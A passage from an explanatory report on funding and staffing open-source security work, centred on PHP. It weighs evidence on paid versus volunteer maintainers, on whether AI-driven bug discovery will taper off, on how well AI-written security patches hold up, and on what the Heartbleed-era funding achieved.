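Hosting companies could do more than individual owners, because a single host can upgrade thousands of sites. The host could give customers six months' notice, offer a test copy of each site on the new version, and charge extra to those who stay on the old one. Some customers would complain or leave, which is probably why many hosts keep old versions available.

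#### Protection by default

Some changes make software safer without users having to act. Composer, the tool PHP developers use to install libraries, now by default blocks library versions that a published security notice lists as vulnerable. This protects developers when they add or update libraries, even if they never read security news.

Automatic blocking can exclude safe versions by mistake. The PHP Foundation's guide describes how, in April 2026, GitHub changed the list of affected versions in a notice about PHPUnit, a testing tool. Composer then blocked every older version of PHPUnit, including a series that never had the flaw. Mistakes like this can lead developers to turn the blocking off.

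Composer installs libraries rather than the PHP engine, so it could not have stopped PHP2Shell. The nearest equivalent for the engine is automatic updating by the operating system. Ubuntu installs its own security updates automatically by default, but administrators who get PHP from an outside source such as Ondřej Surý's repository have to set this up themselves. Adding a prompt to do so during installation would take little work and might protect many servers the next time a fix is released while their administrators are asleep.

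### The reply that reform needs paid time

People who want more funding can accept most of these proposals and still point out that somebody has to carry them out. Although a new voting rule is free, the plans as a whole cost money. *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*, Krčmář's Czech report on the plans, mentions more experts, auditors and tools alongside a better security policy.

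The limits on maintainers' work also depend on paid staff. Volunteers can forward a flood of bad reports only if someone else has time to read them. At PHP, that is largely the job of a team whose lead had six months of funding, and part of his task was to write a plan for what would happen after the funding ended. Without that team, volunteers could still refuse reports, but nobody would be there to check whether the refused ones were real.

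Other languages have the same expense. Alpha-Omega is paying $250,000 for a project to improve the security of CPAN, the main library of Perl code, and to speed up its handling of CVEs. That is about a third of the PHP Foundation's total spending in 2025.

Supporting old versions would also take a lot of work. PHP's November release fixed 17 vulnerabilities. If all of them affected an older version, and each fix took four hours to adapt and test, supporting that version would add 68 hours of work. Three such versions would add 204 hours, or about five weeks for a full-time developer, and the work would fall to people who already can't keep up with reports.

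The owners who need those fixes are the obvious people to pay for them. Zend already sells PHP support, but owners who won't pay for an upgrade may not pay for support either. If the PHP project gave them the fixes for free, they would have even less reason to upgrade.

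## Where the positions part and what the evidence says

The argument over who should pay is partly about fairness, which no study can settle, and partly about facts. Companies and governments would be wasting their money if paying maintainers didn't produce faster fixes, or if it drove away volunteers. A permanent fund makes less sense if AI will soon have found all the old bugs. If AI models could write the fixes, AI companies could help a great deal without hiring anyone.

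### Does pay produce faster fixes?

Much of the research on paying maintainers is about small donations. GitHub Sponsors, which began in May 2019, lets anyone send a developer a monthly or one-off payment, often as little as $5. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that sponsorship slightly increased development activity in the short term but did not significantly change discussion. That is discouraging for security, because much of a maintainer's security work is reading and answering reports.

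In the same study's survey of maintainers, about half (50.4%) said sponsorship motivated them fully or a great deal, and 22.5% said it had no such effect. Only 20.7% were satisfied with the amount, which may explain why so little changed, since a few dollars a month is not enough to let someone cut back on a paid job.

Research from before GitHub Sponsors, summarised in *GitHub Sponsors* (2022), is a little more encouraging. Projects that received donations made more changes for a short time afterwards and resolved issues faster. But active, popular projects were also more likely to receive donations, so some of them might have sped up anyway. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) still describes the effects of this kind of funding as understudied, although the number of developers who can receive it more than tripled between June 2022 and March 2026, to 49,148.

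Salaries are closer to what the PHP Foundation offers. *How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (Zhang and Qin, 2024) compared the two groups in the Rust programming language project. Paid core developers contributed more often than unpaid ones, and paid developers were more likely to become long-term contributors. This matters for PHP because expertise in its engine takes years to develop. However, employers probably prefer to hire people who already seem likely to stay, so pay may explain only part of the difference.

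Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how much a large paid team can do. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Mozilla fixed 258 in all of 2025, based on monthly figures that software developer Simon Willison copied from Mozilla's chart. Over 100 people contributed code to the 2026 effort, while others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla admits that the work meant long days.

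Other open-source projects were much slower, with known fixes for only 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by 22 May. Staffing probably explains much of the difference, but Mozilla had also built its own system for filtering and testing findings and chosen to prioritize the work.

A funder could get a much clearer answer by awarding grants at random among suitable applicants, then comparing the share of confirmed vulnerabilities that funded and unfunded projects fix within 90 days. Suppose unfunded projects fix 12%, the share of Anthropic's reports with a known fix in November, and a grant doubles that to 24%. With one vulnerability from each project, the trial would need about 160 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $25,000 each, the 160 grants would cost $4 million, the amount Anthropic donated when it launched Project Glasswing. If grants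 raised the share only to 18%, the trial would need about 550 projects in each group.

### Does pay drive volunteers away?

A volunteer who sees a colleague earning money for the same work might stop doing it for free. This could be a problem at PHP, where volunteers and contractors sit on the same security team.

Research on how company involvement affects volunteers is mixed. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) lists the loss of volunteers as one effect, and notes that volunteers tend to contribute to communities with non-profit sponsors. It also cites Osterloh and colleagues' finding that companies can increase volunteer participation when they act as collaborators. Paid developers from the same company prefer to help each other and talk internally, which could leave volunteers out of decisions. These developers may also feel torn between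 their employer's goals and the project's.

PHP's arrangement avoids some of these problems. The Foundation is a non-profit, its contractors live in eight countries, and the project votes in public on changes to the language. A company that hired five PHP developers for one office would be more likely to create a closed group.

Zhang and Qin asked Rust's volunteers what they thought of paid developers and found some prejudice against them. They also found that, among the paid developers, those who contributed only once sent larger changes and those on the edge of the project built more features. Both can take a lot of reviewing, so some of the resentment may come from the extra work rather than the money. If so, paying someone to review volunteers' changes should cause less resentment than paying someone to write new features.

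The Foundation's 42% share of the 2025 changes to PHP's core doesn't show whether volunteers have left. Its contractors would have that share if volunteers made 100 changes and contractors added 72, but also if volunteers cut back from 100 changes to 58 and contractors made the other 42. The project gains 72 changes in the first case and none in the second.

PHP's public code history could help tell these cases apart. A researcher could count unpaid contributors each year before and after the Foundation's launch, then compare the trend with that of similar languages whose funding didn't change. They would have to count separately the volunteers who became contractors, because the project kept them. They would also need to know who works on PHP on their employer's time, which the code history doesn't record.

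On the evidence so far, projects have reason to be careful about how they pay people, because they could lose volunteers. But that risk is a weak reason to pay no one, especially since overwork can drive volunteers away too.

### Will the flood of reports end?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the most optimistic answer. It argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla was reassured that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them. If AI models don't discover new kinds of flaw, people who fix the known kinds can eventually catch up.

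#### Firefox six months later

Firefox 159 came out on 27 October with 167 security patches, according to Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Mozilla fixed about that many vulnerabilities in eight typical months of 2025. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) gives the severity of the patched vulnerabilities, which we can compare with Mozilla's figures for those that Mythos found in April.

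| Severity | Found by Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | All CVEs in Firefox 159 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 (66%) | 108 (65%) |
| Moderate | 80 (30%) | 52 (31%) |
| Low | 11 (4%) | 7 (4%) |
| Total | 271 | 167 |

The proportions are almost identical, so Mozilla doesn't seem to be running out of serious bugs and moving on to trivial ones. Most of the high-severity bugs would not be enough on their own for an attacker to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence. Mozilla rates a memory error as high-severity without checking whether anyone could build a working attack from it, which leaves more time for repairs.

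The total is harder to interpret. In April, Mozilla grouped the bugs it had found itself, and three CVEs in Firefox 150 covered 316 of them. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, so comparing CVE counts would falsely show a huge rise. Counting individual bugs shows a fall of almost half, from at least 316 to 167. But Mozilla has released versions more often since September, which leaves less time for fixes to collect in each one, so the number of bugs fixed per week may not have fallen.

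#### Old bugs and new ones

Even if the old bugs are finite, developers keep adding new ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, searchers find 40% of those present at the start of each year, and developers add 50 a year. The searchers find 400 in the first year, 260 in the second, 176 in the third and 126 in the fourth. The number keeps falling towards 50, the number of new flaws developers add each year.

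Better tools can interrupt the decline. If a new model in the fourth year finds 70% of the flaws instead of 40%, that year's total rises to 220, after the earlier decline had given maintainers good reason to think the worst was over.

Something like this happened at curl. In October 2025, its maintainers finished checking 809 potential issues from the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real problems. In *Daniel's week, October 17, 2025*, Stenberg (2025) thought the maintainers had mostly done the easy fixes and saw "a diminishing return", but said they would have to wait and see. The project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in the first ten and a half months of 2026.

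In April 2026, *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) proposed two signs that a project is running out of bugs. The flaws people find should be increasingly recent, because only new mistakes would be left, and the number of bug fixes should drop. Neither had begun to happen at curl. In the summer, the project made 302 bug fixes in a 70-day release cycle, or about four a day. In November, Stenberg counted a little over 200 in just over three weeks, or about nine a day. The summer figure is low partly because the cycle overlapped with curl's July pause, but there is no sign of a drop.

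Publishing a fix can also bring in more reports. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces new vulnerabilities, many researchers give them to their AI models to search for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. In October he expected no decrease in reports for at least several months.

The number of new flaws developers will add is uncertain. PHP already receives nearly twice as many proposed changes as it did a year ago, and more code usually brings more mistakes. Mozilla warns that AI-written programs could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case bugs might multiply faster than anyone could find them. But it also plans to have AI check every change to Firefox as developers add it, so that fewer new bugs reach users.

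Safer programming languages would help, but perhaps less than their supporters hope. Stenberg estimates that a language like Rust would have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities (17%). The share might be higher for PHP's engine, since both October flaws were memory errors.

The best test would be to give each new AI model the same old version of a program. If a much stronger model found no serious flaws that earlier ones had missed, there would be few old bugs left for AI to find. Scanning only the current version can't show this, because that version contains both old mistakes and new ones. Firefox and curl would be good candidates, and the test would cost little more than the scans.

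Maintainers would stay busy for some time even if nobody found another flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that Project Glasswing found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in its first month. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to open-source projects. Some of the rest must be in companies' own products, but others were probably still waiting for someone to check and report them.

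#### Reports that nobody answers

The workload could also fall because maintainers stop responding. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120,918 bug reports to 101 open-source projects from January 2024 to September 2026. One AI model labeled the reports, a second repeated the work, and people resolved the disagreements. The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because people don't always admit to using AI.

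Liu and colleagues distinguish bugs that AI discovered from bugs that people ran into and then used AI to diagnose or describe. Maintainers did slightly more work on the second kind than on ordinary reports, but they replied to fewer than 20% of the AI-discovered bugs within 30 days. Of 160 such reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict.

The study uses public bug trackers, but many projects receive vulnerability reports privately, so it can't show how often security teams ignore those reports. It does show that a short queue can be misleading, because a project may seem to have recovered from the flood of reports when its maintainers have given up on some of them.

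### Can AI write the repairs?

AI can write patches that maintainers accept. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo et al., 2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests among 33,596 that AI agents had written by August 2025. Projects merged 52% of the 675 and closed 32% without merging.

But maintainers can accept a bad patch. The researchers ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each change, and 15.4% of the pull requests triggered at least one new security warning. Some may have been false alarms, but projects merged many of the flagged changes. They also often turned down pull requests because the discussion had gone quiet or the tests were missing, so a rejection doesn't prove that the patch was wrong.

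1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) measured correctness directly. Two models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote thousands of patches for six recent vulnerabilities. 1Password, a password manager company, had expected more than 67% to succeed, but only 26% fixed the flaw without side effects. Another 20% fixed it but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 54% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

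The models' patches succeeded 31% of the time when the models had correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, compared with 15% when the information was wrong. More than a third of the successful patches were fragile because they only blocked the known route to the dangerous code and left that code in place.

The 26% result is not a reliable measure of AI's general success rate. 1Password chose vulnerabilities whose fixes involved several parts of a program, and it admits that its cost limits and default settings may have hurt the models' results. Stronger models have come out since. The test also had no human comparison group, and experts make mistakes too, as PHP's incomplete October fix shows.

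Each attempt at a patch cost between $2.11 and $2.81, so at a 26% success rate one good patch costs roughly $8 to $11 to generate. Somebody then has to identify it. If an expert needs two hours to check each patch, finding a good one takes nearly eight hours on average, or about $550 at the $72 an hour in Contrast's example. Cheaper AI would barely change that total. Better automatic tests could reduce it a lot, and Anthropic told 1Password that the solution was to check patches by running them instead of just reading them.

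#### How maintainers judge AI's patches

Liu and colleagues studied fixes that people suggested in bug reports. Maintainers used 17% of the 83 fixes that had clearly come from AI and rejected 54%. They used 21% of the other suggested fixes and rejected 50%. Among suggestions from the same quarter, the odds that maintainers would use an AI fix were about half the odds for other fixes. With only 83 AI fixes, the real difference could be much larger or quite small.

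Reviewers may also favour a patch for the wrong reasons. In the experiment in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants studied four real vulnerabilities and chose between two plausible patches for each, without knowing that two AI models had written them. Apart from correctness, they preferred patches that clearly explained the fix, kept the program's original functions and looked easy to install. Those are sensible preferences, but AI models are very good at writing clear explanations, including for things that are wrong. Such an explanation could easily persuade a tired maintainer with twenty patches to review.

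#### AI with an engineer

Patch the Planet has had better results by having engineers check the models' work. By early November, projects had accepted 70% of its patches, up from 58% in the first week, and the rest were still open. Trail of Bits' tracker has no category for rejected patches, so we can't tell whether maintainers turned any down.

Trail of Bits quotes one maintainer who said the patches needed only minor tweaks and another who was glad to hand over triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. These comments suggest that maintainers valued the engineers at least as much as the models, though the company chose which comments to publish.

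| Source | What it counted | Succeeded | Did not succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbi and colleagues | 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents | 52% merged | 32% closed, 15% open |
| 1Password | 6,080 AI patches for six difficult flaws | 26% fixed cleanly | 20% had side effects, 54% failed or added a flaw |
| Liu and colleagues | 83 AI fixes suggested in bug reports | 17% used | 54% rejected, the rest unresolved |
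| Trail of Bits | 679 patches that engineers prepared with AI | 70% accepted | 30% open |

The sources in the table measure different things, so the percentages can't be used to rank the tools. Still, the percentages indicate that AI companies probably couldn't replace paid engineers by sending unchecked patches. At present, an engineer with a good model can save maintainers a lot of work, but someone has to pay the engineer.

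Maintainers are starting to use AI. Liu and colleagues found that AI was involved in 0.07% of maintainers' replies in 2024 and 6.88% in August 2026. Maintainers used it mostly to investigate code and suggest fixes. The practice is still far from widespread, since five projects accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 2026 replies involving AI.

A project could test whether AI-drafted patches save time by randomly choosing half of its confirmed flaws for developers to fix from an AI draft and having them fix the rest from scratch. It would record the hours until each fix was merged, including review, and count a year later how many fixes were incomplete or had broken something. A high acceptance rate would not be enough evidence, because checking a draft could take as long as writing a new patch.

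### Does money raised in a crisis last?

In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library many websites use to encrypt traffic. It let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and private keys. As with PHP, the public learned that a handful of people with very little money maintained software that much of the internet relied on.

The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative that same month to find and fund neglected projects. OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed?* reports that 19 companies agreed to an initial fund of almost $4 million. On 29 May, the Linux Foundation (2014) announced five new backers, the first projects to receive money and an audit of OpenSSL. By 2015 the backers, which included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook, had committed about $5.5 million over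 three years, according to eWeek (2015), or roughly $1.8 million a year.

The money paid two key OpenSSL maintainers, Steve Henson and Andy Polyakov, and let the team hold its first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. OpenSSL also received direct donations after Heartbleed, but OpenForum Europe expected those to stop without regular campaigning.

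The initiative lasted about six years, until the Linux Foundation merged it into OpenSSF in 2020. Alpha-Omega now spends over $7 million a year, nearly four times what the companies promised after Heartbleed. Funding for open-source security therefore outlasted the crisis, though much of the growth followed later security scares, including the surge in AI-generated reports.

The companies' funding still missed important projects. In 2022, eight years after Heartbleed, Lasse Collin was still maintaining XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. The companies had set out to support this kind of project, but there were far more of them than the money could fund.

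Without a disaster, companies may not respond at all. During its July 2026 pause, curl kept helping customers who paid for support. Stenberg had thought this might persuade worried companies to buy a contract, but none did, and he concluded that they weren't worried. They may have been right about curl that month, since no emergency followed. But their inaction suggests that maintainers will struggle to raise money by warning companies about problems before they happen.

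The PHP Foundation can ask companies for money while they still remember the October vulnerabilities. The response to Heartbleed suggests asking for commitments of several years, as the Core Infrastructure Initiative did, because donations to PHP fell within two years of the Foundation's launch. A three-year commitment signed this winter would still fund PHP's maintenance in 2029.
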